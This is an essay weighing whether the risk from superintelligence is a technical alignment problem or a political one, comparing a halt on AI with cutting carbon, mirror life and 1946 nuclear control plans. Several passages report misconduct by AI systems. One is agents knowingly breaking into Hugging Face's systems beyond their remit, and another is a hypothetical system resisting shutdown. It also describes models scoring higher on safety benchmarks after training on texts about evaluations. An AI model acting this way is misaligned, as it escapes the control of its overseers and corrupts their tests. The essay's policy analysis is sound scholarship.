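# Not building advanced AI: whether the risk from AI is a technical or a political problem

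## The claim that AI alone lacks a known remedy

People who study catastrophic risks usually list advanced artificial intelligence (AI) alongside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. A common view is that people already know how to deal with the other dangers and lack only the will, whereas nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. The best-known version comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research on neural networks (programs that learn from data by adjusting connections between many simple units) underlies present-day AI. Hinton left Google in spring 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Inquirer Technology's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’* (2023) carried an interview he gave Reuters on 5 May.

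Hinton told Reuters that AI might prove "more urgent" than climate change, though he did not want to play climate change down. He said the advice on climate change was easy: "you just stop burning carbon", and eventually things would be all right. For AI, he said, "it's not at all clear what you should do". That spring, thousands of people, including Elon Musk and several leading researchers, had signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Hinton shared their fear that AI might threaten human existence, but he called a pause in research "utterly unrealistic" and wanted a great deal of effort to go into working out a solution instead.

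The first remark depends on the second. Hinton's advice about carbon is to stop doing the thing that causes the harm, and the parallel advice about AI, to stop building it, is just as easy to state. He could find no clear advice for AI only because he had already ruled out stopping as something that would not happen. He did not apply the same test to carbon, since he still counted stopping as the answer even though governments and oil companies showed little sign of doing so in 2023.

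Hinton had two reasons for treating AI differently, both reported in *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023). On CNN he argued that if the United States stopped developing AI, "China wouldn't". On Twitter he wrote that the possible benefits were so large that development should continue, with comparable resources going to safety. The first reason concerns whether a pause could work. The second is a reason not to want a pause at all, so it would stand even if China agreed to stop.

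In October 2024, in a telephone call recorded just after he learned of his Nobel Prize in Physics, Hinton repeated the comparison more sharply than he had made it to Reuters (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Geoffrey Hinton*). He said that everybody knows what to do about the climate and "it's just a question of the political will", with profitable companies standing in the way. He wished he had a "simple recipe" for AI, but said he did not. Two months later, Kalvapalle (2024), reporting for the University of Toronto, quoted him describing a sequence of finding out what causes the problem, getting scientific agreement on how to fix it, and only then turning to politics, as in "the early days of climate change". On this account, AI resembles climate change at an earlier stage, and the difference between them could disappear once the science is done.

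### A partial change of position

As late as July 2025, Hinton saw no chance that anyone would halt AI development. In a podcast interview, One Decision's *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), he said the "only hope" was to work out how to build a benevolent superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. When a host suggested a worldwide treaty modelled on nuclear disarmament, Hinton answered that it wouldn't work because AI does too much good and is too hard to monitor.

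Three months later, Hinton joined scientists and other public figures in signing a statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it can be built safely, as Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on 22 October. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that organised the statement, later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

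It is unclear how much Hinton changed his mind. One can sign a call for something one thinks unlikely, and a ban on superintelligence would leave a great deal of AI development alone, while the letter he rejected in 2023 covered everything above GPT-4. Still, in July he had seen hope only in building a benevolent superintelligence, and in October he endorsed not building one for the time being. His remarks since then have been mixed. Wood (2026), in *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, reports that he told Australian radio that nobody knows whether people could keep such systems under control, and that it would be foolish to build them before solving that problem. Weeks later, in an interview summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he insisted again that AI as a whole will not stop, and asked instead that companies prove a frontier model safe before release, as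 drug makers must with a new medicine. TechRadar's *‘It might be that we would have been better off’* reports his remark that people might have done better "never developing it".

By late 2026, Hinton clearly advised against building superintelligence yet, but he strongly doubted that AI companies and governments would hold back. This was close to his position on carbon in 2023.

### The contrast as a general claim

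Hinton compared AI with climate change alone, but the argument extends easily to the other large risks. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which Hinton signed in 2023, places the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The statement ranks these dangers together without comparing their remedies. Someone who adds Hinton's comparison to that list gets the following argument, called *the contrast* from here on:

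1. For nuclear war, pandemics and climate change there is a *known remedy*: a course of action that people already understand and that would remove most of the risk if everyone concerned followed it.
2. Those concerned fail to follow it because they lack the political will.
3. For AI there is no known remedy, because nobody knows how to make a system more capable than its makers do what they intend.
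4. Therefore more political will would do most to reduce the first three risks, and more technical knowledge would do most to reduce the risk from AI.

The conclusion is about *bottlenecks*. A bottleneck is the missing element that would reduce a risk most if it were supplied, given what one holds fixed.

The first premise fits nuclear weapons and climate change better than it fits pandemics. States could dismantle their warheads, and economies could stop burning fossil fuels. Laboratories could also give up the experiments most likely to release a dangerous virus, but viruses that pass to humans from animals call for vaccines and surveillance, which is partly a technical problem. A defender of the contrast with AI can answer that the methods are familiar and mostly need more funding. That seems roughly right, but "everyone knows what to do" is still less exactly true of pandemics than of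 carbon emissions.

Other writers also set AI apart, but on different grounds. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument that states have an international duty to regulate AI, distinguishes AI from climate change and biodiversity loss because with AI "we may have only one shot at getting this right". Hinton makes the same point in an interview reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, saying that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". This strengthens the third premise, because engineers normally learn how to make a thing safe by watching it fail. If the first serious failure leaves no chance to try again, they must have that knowledge beforehand. Having only one chance is at least as good a reason not to make the attempt.

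Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. On If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to their book, *Isn’t the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?* says that AI differs from other dangers in how much money goes into it. A significant fraction of the world's economy goes into making AI more capable, while investors are not putting tens of billions of dollars into "creating superviruses". This difference has little to do with missing knowledge, because people are paying to bring the danger about and can stop.

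### Why alignment counts as unsolved

The third premise depends on *alignment*, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when it is more capable than they are. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (December 2024), Hinton explains why companies can't simply program the systems they build to behave. Programmers write the procedure by which a neural network learns, but the network then extracts its structure from the data, and nobody wrote that structure or knows exactly how it will work. An engineer can fix a conventional program by finding and changing the faulty lines, whereas the developer of a neural network has to rely on rewards, penalties and examples of good behaviour, which Hinton compares to the means a parent has with a child.

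*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides possible failures into two kinds. In a specification failure, the developers give the system the wrong target. In a generalization failure, the target is right, but the system learns to pursue something else.

Specification fails easily because developers cannot write down everything they want and have to train on a stand-in. They commonly collect people's judgements of which answers they prefer, fit a model that predicts those judgements, and then train the AI system to score well on the predictions. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Gao and colleagues on the effect of optimising harder for such a stand-in. Performance by the true measure rose at first and then fell, while the system's score on the stand-in kept improving.

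Generalization is difficult because any training set is finite and the world keeps producing new situations. A system given one goal will also form subgoals. On the One Decision podcast, Hinton gave the example of a system tasked with getting from Britain to North America, which will work out that it must first reach an airport. That subgoal is harmless, but the worry is that a far more capable system would find it useful to prevent people from switching it off. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes Hinton as saying that the main concern of present systems is "to achieve whatever goal you give them", rather than human well-being.

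The problem also appears in systems well short of superintelligence. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated. According to Großmann, it classed the break-in as a "misalignment incident" because the agents had recognised that the attack went beyond what their developers intended and had carried on. One of them wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A clearer instruction would not obviously have helped, because the agent already understood the limit.

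Developers may not be able to test a system thoroughly before relying on it. Großmann cites a 2026 proof by Agarwal about the problem of checking whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property for every possible input. For simple feed-forward networks the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays practical as the network grows. For systems able to carry out any computation it is undecidable, so no procedure can answer correctly in every case. A finite number of observations can't settle the matter either when the range of inputs has no bound. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, and similar limits apply to ordinary software, parts of which engineers still verify every day. The results rule out a general test for alignment, but they leave open the possibility that people could have good grounds to trust a particular system built with checking in mind.

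Practical tests also have a weakness, because models' familiarity with them may inflate the results. In another 2026 study that Großmann cites, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

Superintelligence makes all this worse, because people would have to supervise a system whose work they could no longer judge. Hinton knows of only one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother, which took a lot of evolution to produce. Researchers disagree about how hard alignment is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports a range of expert estimates and describes the field as "nascent", with little progress so far. The paper proposes a long halt, so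 its judgement is not neutral. But even researchers who expect alignment to be easy cannot currently show that a superintelligent system would do what its makers intend. That is all the third premise requires, provided alignment is the only remedy worth considering.

Großmann goes further and doubts that anyone could solve alignment once and for all. Human values differ between people and change over time, partly under the influence of AI, and systems that are each aligned can still do damage together. He allows that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable in restricted conditions, but argues that safety in general takes continuing work by institutions as well as engineers. If he is right, a breakthrough in alignment research would not remedy the risk from AI in the way that ending the burning of carbon would remedy climate change.

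### Hardin's technical solutions

The contrast treats AI as a technical problem and the other risks as political ones. The American ecologist Garrett Hardin set out the standard version of this distinction in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), an essay on population growth. He defined a *technical solution* as one that requires "a change only in the techniques of the natural sciences" and little or no change in human values or ideas of morality. He complained that scientific journals almost always assume that the problem under discussion has a technical solution.

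Hardin thought that a class of problems has no technical solution. His simplest example is noughts and crosses. No technique of play can beat an opponent who understands the game, so a player set on winning has to do something else, such as hit the opponent over the head. He put population growth in the same class because he believed that better farming could not solve it while people were free to have as many children as they liked. He was following Jerome Wiesner and Herbert York, who had reached a similar conclusion about the nuclear arms race. One can reject Hardin's views on population, as many people do, and still accept his definition of a technical solution.

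By that definition, "stop burning carbon" is not a technical solution, because it requires companies, governments and households to behave differently. It is a *political solution*, one that works by changing what people, companies or states agree or are compelled to do. Alignment would be a technical solution, or nearly one, because developers would adopt new methods and almost everyone else could carry on as before. So when Hinton said that the answer was obvious for the climate and missing for AI, he was comparing a political solution to one problem with a technical solution to the other. In April 2026 he came close to putting the technical and political sides of the AI problem together. Tuoi Tre News' *Unregulated AI like speeding with no steering wheel* quotes him as saying, "We don't know whether we can co-exist with super intelligent AI," and then, "But we are constructing it."

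The reply to this claim is that AI also has a known political remedy, which is not to build the dangerous systems. The problem looks purely technical only if one assumes that somebody will build them. Is "do not build it" a remedy in the same sense as "stop burning carbon", or does something about AI disqualify it?

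## The argument that not building AI is a known remedy

The case for counting "do not build it" as a remedy takes four steps:

1. The catastrophe in question happens only if someone builds sufficiently advanced AI.
2. Not building it requires no scientific discovery.
3. People call nuclear war and climate change solved in principle only because a known course of action would work if everyone followed it.
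4. By that standard, the risk from AI is solved in principle too.

The argument concerns the catastrophe Hinton fears, in which people lose control to a superintelligence. It does not cover fraud, job losses or other harms from weaker systems.

Versions of this argument have circulated for years. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) complained that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down, and asked them to at least consider it seriously. The founder of Evitable, a group that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, wrote in *ai is not inevitable* that governments could get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them, and that "the barriers here are political, not technical". Sharpe came to the same idea at the end of a twelve-week course on AI safety. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (2025) calls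 restraint an "obvious (though not easy) solution". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work.) Sharpe then found that others had been writing the same thing for years.

In November 2024 the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, made the argument in an essay for TIME. It suggested that people had stayed passive about the risk of extinction partly because there "did not seem to be a solution", and argued that a treaty is one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group around Yudkowsky and Soares, came to the argument through two decades of technical work on alignment. Its researchers judged the field nowhere near able to give a superintelligence the right goals. In *The Problem* (2025), they write that the main way to avoid catastrophe is not to build superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that they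 can do it safely.

### Knowing where to stop

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since nobody can lose control to a superintelligence that does not exist. But developers might build one without realising it. MIRI warns that it is hard to predict at what point AI becomes superintelligent, so people who want to avoid building it have to stop some way short. How far short is partly a scientific question, which gives some reason to doubt the second premise.

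The treaty proposed in TIME has this problem. Signatory countries, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI got too close to a loss of control. The Observatory could not say where that threshold was and left the question to the AI safety institutes, which several governments had set up to evaluate models.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) develops the proposal in more detail and reviews where others would set the limit. Most would base it on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because more compute tends to produce a more capable model and regulators can detect and count the chips. But the proposed limits ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and any limit would need regular revision because better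 algorithms achieve the same ability with less compute. Tests for dangerous abilities don't solve the problem either, because nobody yet knows how to make them valid, reliable and comprehensive, according to Scholefield and colleagues.

A halt that stopped development exactly at the edge of danger would therefore need science that nobody has, but a cruder halt would not. Grace points out that obstructing a car or a country takes much less understanding than making it run well, and that ignorant regulations slow down whole fields every day, usually by accident. Without the science, the halt has to be wider, and it will stop some systems that would have been harmless. Similarly, one can sensibly advise the world to stop burning carbon without knowing exactly how much warming is safe. So the second premise holds for a broad halt and becomes weaker as the halt gets narrower.

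### A loose standard and a strict one

"Solved in principle" in the third premise can mean two things. On a loose standard, which is the one in the contrast's first premise, a course of action counts as a remedy if it would work with everyone complying. On a strict standard, it counts only if people could get it adopted given today's governments, companies and rivalries.

Political philosophers argue over similar standards. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, traces one such debate to John Rawls, who worked out principles of justice on the assumption that everyone would comply with them. Rawls's critics object that we can use such a theory to identify who is failing to do their part, but not to work out how the others should respond.

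Another debate concerns what makes a policy feasible. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood discusses an account he had proposed with Geoffrey Brennan, on which something is feasible for an agent who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. On this account, it is feasible for the Australian government to process and resettle refugees in Australia, because it would succeed if it tried, even though it is strongly disposed not to. Eradicating recreational drugs is infeasible because the government would fail however hard it tried. Unwillingness alone therefore doesn't make something infeasible, which seems right in ordinary cases. For example, Southwood could do a chicken dance in front of his boss, even though he almost certainly won't.

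David Wiens, in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, objects that such accounts miss the obstacles that keep people from trying. In an example from Southwood that illustrates this worry, the swimmer Michael Phelps has such a phobia of jellyfish that he cannot bring himself to enter the water to save someone from drowning. Phelps would succeed if he tried, yet many people would hesitate to say that he can save the person.

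Neither standard supports the claim that AI alone lacks a remedy. On the loose standard AI has one, because nobody would lose control to a superintelligence if everyone declined to build it. On the strict standard AI may well lack a remedy, but so do nuclear war and climate change, since states still have warheads and economies still burn fossil fuel although people have known for decades that they could stop. AI stands out only if one applies the loose standard to the other risks and the strict standard to AI, as Hinton did in 2023 when he contrasted carbon emissions with AI.

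A person can consistently accept the loose claim about AI and doubt the strict one. Sharpe, for example, calls restraint the obvious solution but thinks a pause on all frontier AI was neither feasible nor quite warranted in 2025.

A defender of the contrast can reply that feasibility comes in degrees, and that abstaining from superintelligence may be much less feasible than cutting emissions, which many countries have at least begun to do. Even if that is true, it compares one political difficulty with another and doesn't support the idea that the difficulty with AI is scientific. It also isn't obviously true. The founder of Evitable expects superintelligence to be easier to prevent than nuclear weapons were, because nobody has it yet.

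A more awkward point for both sides is that "everyone" is not an agent who can try. Southwood observes that even if each member of a group could do their part, they might not be able to work together. A worldwide halt might be like resettling refugees, which a government can simply decide to do, or like eradicating drugs, where governments try and people carry on anyway. Which it is depends on enforcement, and the loose standard leaves that out for both carbon and AI.

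### Ambition in alignment and in politics

People have also tended to hold abstention to a higher standard than alignment. Grace opens her essay with an imaginary conversation in which some people propose to save the world from AI by designing a godlike, perfectly good AI. When told that this sounds extremely ambitious, they answer that it is important and that they are extremely smart, so it could work. A decade and a half later, they give up. Someone then suggests trying to stop the dangerous AI, and they reply that this would mean coordinating many people, and that they aren't delusional.

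Grace's strongest view is that work on slowing AI down and work on alignment shouldn't be held to such different standards of ambition. In alignment, "mountainous challenges are met with enthusiasm for mountainous efforts". Slowing AI down is hard too, but she doubts that it is much harder than designing safe versions of machines that could take over the world, and doing so before anyone else designs dangerous ones. If Yudkowsky had brought the can't-do attitude applied to slowing AI down to alignment in 2005, she says, he would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

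Her complaint bears directly on the contrast, which treats alignment as a missing element that research could supply, though nobody knows whether it will. On the strict standard, the question is whether people can solve alignment in the world as it is, in the time they have. MIRI thinks they probably can't. It thinks the work could easily take several generations of researchers, and it doubts that the world has that long.

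The double standard is partly defensible. A few hundred researchers can make progress on alignment without anyone's permission, whereas a halt requires people who want to carry on to consent or be defeated. Grace replies in part that slowing down covers much more than a world treaty. It also includes a general decline in funding, a shift of money and researchers towards less risky work, and a stop to particular kinds of work until there is strong confidence that they are safe. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for this. Alignment also depends on other people, because developers would have to adopt any method researchers found.

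Grace was describing conversations in her own part of the field in 2022, and she warned that other people's experience might differ. She guessed that some efforts to slow AI down would be a good idea, but she mainly asked people to think about it. Judging a policy infeasible tends to prevent that. Southwood notes that people usually treat feasibility as a condition for considering an option at all, so they never weigh an option they judge infeasible against the others, as they would one they judged merely expensive. He warns that misguided ideas about feasibility can lead people "to make apologies for the status quo".

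### Whether the remedy is trivial

Someone might accept all this and still object that if "don't do it" counts as a known remedy, then every harm people cause has one, and it is hardly worth pointing out that AI does too. People could prevent every road death by not driving, but nobody calls that a solution to road safety.

However, "stop burning carbon" has the same form as "don't build AI". Anyone who dismisses the advice about AI as trivial must also dismiss the advice about carbon, which removes the basis for the contrast between the two.

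The objection is also wrong about why people reject the advice to "stop driving". Following it would prevent road deaths, but driving is worth a great deal to people and any one trip carries little risk. Those who think superintelligence would probably be catastrophic believe its risks outweigh its benefits. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in soon. Grace says that keeping such a technology out of one's utopia is about as Luddite as refusing to have radioactive toothpaste there. Superintelligence is also not something people already depend on, as they do on cars. Someone who thinks the danger is much smaller may reasonably weigh things differently, but then the dispute is over whether the remedy is worth the benefits it gives up.

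Not building advanced AI can also be broken down into concrete steps. MIRI wants governments to create what it calls an off switch, the arrangements they would need to shut down or ban frontier AI projects. Governments would identify the relevant parties, track the hardware, restrict advanced work to a limited number of monitored and secured sites, and decide in advance who would do what in a shutdown.

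The objection is partly right, because not building superintelligent agents leaves the alignment problem unsolved. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* (2025) distinguishes avoiding the problem from handling it and solving it. People avoid it if they never build such agents. They handle it if they build them without losing control but cannot safely use their main abilities, and they solve it if they can. By these definitions the world is currently avoiding the problem, "though perhaps, not for much longer". Hinton was right that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, but it doesn't follow that nobody knows how to avoid being killed by one.

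### Giving up the benefits

A better objection is that a world that doesn't build superintelligence gives up any benefits it would have brought, whereas a country that replaces coal with wind and solar power still has electricity. Those benefits might include cures for many diseases.

But Hinton's advice was just to stop burning carbon. The substitutes that make this bearable took decades of engineering, so anyone who calls climate change solved because clean energy exists is partly crediting a technical solution. Before solar panels and batteries became cheap, climate change already had a known remedy by the loose standard, though a painful one, and AI is in roughly the same position now.

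Superintelligence also has partial substitutes. Grace thought that narrow systems for jobs such as medical research might do a lot for health and longevity, though she noted that others disagree. Carlsmith lists AI that does not act as an agent, agents with uneven abilities, and ways of enhancing human thought, and accepts that some of these might be slower or more expensive. Sharpe adopts Anthony Aguirre's rule that developers may build AI that is autonomous, general or highly intelligent, perhaps two of the three, but never all three. Sharpe judged that the language models of 2025 met this rule because they were not agentic planners. A year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the rule may be hard to keep to.

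The Existential Risk Observatory designed its treaty with the benefits of AI in mind. It would allow existing AI, because the Observatory judged in 2024 that all of it was far below the danger level. It would also allow future systems suited to a single task, such as climate modelling or finding new medicines. Developers could build more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, for example, 0.002% a year (one in 50,000), which the TIME essay gives as the accepted limit for nuclear reactors.

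Nobody can currently show this for a highly capable general system. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's AI safety institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet give confident assurances that a particular system is safe. The last exemption therefore depends on the same science that is missing according to the contrast. Governments could prevent the catastrophe without that science but would need it to recover all the benefits.

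Carlsmith calls safety without the main benefits of advanced AI a "costly non-failure", which seems about right, and he would accept it if necessary. Losing those benefits is a reason to hesitate before abstaining, or to abstain only for a time, but abstaining is still a known remedy.

### A single defector

Climate damage depends on total emissions, so if one country keeps burning coal while the rest stop, the climate is still far better off. With AI, however, a single developer who builds a misaligned superintelligence could undo everyone else's restraint. MIRI concedes that cautious projects may halt without preventing incautious ones from pressing ahead. Yudkowsky made the point more forcefully in a 2022 passage that Grace quotes. He wrote that people can't just decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and the algorithms keep improving. He added that two years after the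 leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well.

Strictly speaking, this objection doesn't refute the claim that the remedy works if everyone complies, because it imagines someone who doesn't. But it does show that abstention is more fragile than cutting emissions, a difference the loose standard leaves out. Cutting emissions helps roughly in proportion to how much people cut, whereas abstention might fail completely because of one exception. How likely an exception is depends on incentives. Grace remarks that the whole world manages not to eat sand without any treaty, because hardly anyone wants to.

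Alignment is fragile in much the same way. The Observatory pointed out in TIME that one friendly AI does not necessarily stop unfriendly ones. Carlsmith accepts that one developer could solve the alignment problem, in his sense, too late to avert a disaster that less careful developers had already set in motion. Even a perfect alignment technique would protect people only if every developer used it, or if the first to have it could restrain the others. If the risk that one actor will defect rules out abstention, it also rules out alignment.

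In the same passage, Yudkowsky wrote that restraint by the powerful actors would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. MIRI now asks for something close to that, an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, with tight control over what goes into making it. It says that oversight by the United States and a few close allies would not be enough.

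### Hard cases

The argument doesn't make every risk a political one, which is a further answer to the charge that it is trivial. If an asteroid is on course for Earth, the first premise fails because people can't avoid the danger by abstaining from something. They need a technique for deflecting the asteroid, however well they cooperate. A new influenza virus that passes from birds to humans is nearly as clear a case.

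A pathogen that people could make but haven't is much more like superintelligence. The best current example is mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and organisms mostly use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. In December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade immune defences and cause disease in humans, animals and plants (National Academies, *Mirror Image Biology*, 2026). Scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to 30 years, according to Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026).

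The usual advice about mirror life is not to create it, even though a reliable defence would take new science, which by the reasoning of the contrast should make it a technical problem. *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (Ireland, 2026) takes its title from the synthetic biologist John Glass, who said that "pretty much everyone agrees" about it. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports a statement from a 2025 biotechnology conference that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) advises the United States to commit clearly to not developing it, even if it suspects others of trying, and treats countermeasures as a limited fallback.

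The condition in the 2025 statement is almost the same as the one MIRI sets for superintelligence. Mirror life also meets the loose standard but does not clearly meet the strict one. Ireland writes that preventing it is proving more difficult than one might think, and scientific bodies did not impose an immediate moratorium. The two cases differ mainly in how much people want the product. Researchers who hope for new medicines from mirror biology are interested in mirror molecules, which they can make without creating a living mirror organism, whereas AI companies are trying to build the dangerous product itself.

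People also disagree far more about the danger from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the real obstacle. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they write that humanity has held back budding technologies before, but may fail to do so this time because people don't understand the threat. Scholefield and colleagues likewise recognise that the public and policymakers may have to see the risk differently before a treaty is possible. They cite Luca Righetti's suggestion that researchers design tests clear enough to convince policymakers that a pause is justified, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon with a model's help. So people may need scientific evidence before they agree not to build advanced AI, even though abstaining requires no scientific discovery.

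The argument is weakest for AI systems that already exist. It is too late not to build them, so the remedy would have to be shutting them down or withdrawing them. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. MIRI expects AI to become more entangled with the world economy, which would make advanced systems more disruptive to shut down. Asking people to give up AI systems they rely on does resemble asking them to stop driving.

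None of this matters much to the argument while existing systems fall well short of superintelligence. But these systems help build their successors, and MIRI expects AI to do an increasing amount of AI research. If systems came to improve themselves with little human involvement, the world could get a superintelligence without anyone separately deciding to build one. Not building it would then mean switching off systems that people were already using before they reached that point.

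## How far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds

People who draw this contrast count nuclear war as a risk with a known remedy because states could dismantle their warheads. In principle, states could also remove the danger by technical means, with defences that stop incoming warheads. The United States tried hard to build such defences in the 1950s and failed. So when these people say everyone knows what to do about nuclear weapons, they must mean disarmament, and they don't treat the lack of a working defence as a reason to call the problem unsolved.

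### Why the arms race had no technical solution

Jerome Wiesner had been President Kennedy's science adviser, and Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and then overseen research at the Pentagon. In *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), they argued that no adequate defence was coming. Hardin opened *The tragedy of the commons* with their conclusion.

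They compared nuclear missiles with the bombers of 1940. In the Battle of Britain the defenders won by shooting down about a tenth of the attacking force. At that rate a bomber and its crew delivered only ten loads of explosive on average, too few to do crippling damage. With hydrogen bombs, one warhead is enough for each target, and an attacker can easily have ten times as many missiles as there are important targets. If a tenth of the missiles get through, the attack succeeds completely, so a defence that stops 90% of them has failed. Wiesner and York reckoned that defence had become about a hundred times harder. (In terms of odds, defenders once won with one interception for every nine bombers that got through. Now nine for every one is too few, which is a factor of 81.)

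Attackers have other advantages too. They choose the moment and the targets, while defenders must stay ready for years and cover everything important. Attackers can also strike the defences first. Nobody can design a defence without knowing something about the weapons it has to stop, so defenders always start later.

This had already happened to the United States twice. In the early 1950s it began to build Sage, a ring of detectors, computers and interceptors around North America to defend against Soviet bombers. Sage would have worked quite well against the forces of the 1950s, but by the early 1960s the Soviet Union also had missiles, which could knock out a few vital installations and clear the way for the bombers. The next system, Nike-Zeus, was meant to protect the 50 to 70 largest population centres by shooting down warheads one at a time. Weapon designers responded with decoys and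 rockets that release several warheads, and the Pentagon abandoned Nike-Zeus. Wiesner and York remarked that work on defences was the best way to get people to invent means of defeating them.

They were equally critical of shelters. Fallout shelters do not protect against blast, and a 15-minute warning leaves too little time to reach a blast shelter, so people would eventually have to live and work underground. The other side's planners would also have to treat a large shelter programme as a possible sign of a coming attack.

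They estimated that the American casualties a Soviet attack could cause had risen from millions in the early 1950s to around 100 million, although American military power had grown throughout. They judged that this dilemma "has no technical solution" and put their hopes in the partial test ban of 1963, then a comprehensive ban, and eventually disarmament. In the complete article, preserved in the CIA's *National Security and the Nuclear Test Ban* (1964), they add that a Soviet expert could have written an almost identical paper.

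Nobody knows how to protect a country from a large nuclear attack. Nuclear war therefore also lacks the known remedy that is supposed to distinguish it and other risks from AI.

Missile defence and AI alignment differ as technical problems. Wiesner and York argued in 1964 that defence would keep losing because attackers study each defence and design around it. I know of no equally strong argument that alignment must fail. Developers train the system as well as its safeguards, so they don't face an opponent with its own laboratories, at least until the system is capable enough to look for ways around the safeguards. This makes alignment research more promising than missile defence was in 1964, but a political remedy would still address the risk.

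### The plans of 1946

The closest nuclear parallel to a halt in AI comes from the first year after Hiroshima. Early in 1946 the US State Department asked five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how the world might control atomic energy. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) thought the arms race had already begun, and in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* they hoped to find a workable plan before it gained too much momentum to stop. Historians call the report the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after the two officials who led the effort.

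The consultants first considered banning atomic bombs while letting every country develop atomic energy for peaceful purposes under inspection, but they unanimously rejected this scheme. Peaceful and military work share many steps, so a country could legally do much of the work for a bomb, and others would have to trust it not to do the rest. Guarding a single uranium enrichment plant would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check individual people as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to keep up with the science, because they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a strong incentive to cheat as well.

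The consultants wanted an international authority to take over all the dangerous work from individual countries. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which draws lessons from this period for technologies such as AI, summarises the plan. The authority would own the mines and plants that produced bomb material, and would supply countries with fuel for their power stations. It would spread its facilities across several countries, so that none gained a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. Inspectors who found a national enrichment plant wouldn't have to work out its purpose, because no country could lawfully run one.

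This was a plan to share a technology, and its supporters had rejected a simple ban because it would sacrifice the benefits. The plan also left open when the United States would stop making bombs, which mattered a great deal to the Soviet Union.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946, made the plan tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, with no veto in the Security Council. The plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned Soviet secrets and then withdrawn with little loss. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and destroying every existing one within three months, while keeping the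 veto. In December ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong about what the episode means for superintelligence, this ended the chance of creating a central authority. Governments settled for the much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957.

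Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan failed for several reasons, any of which might have been enough. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world and trusted each other less every month. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years and so worried too little about a race. After August 1945, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have been enough, but they warn that this is a single case and that the Soviet side is poorly documented.

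None of these causes was ignorance of what to do. The episode is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a treaty on superintelligence, but it is also evidence that a risk can be hard to address even when the remedy is known.

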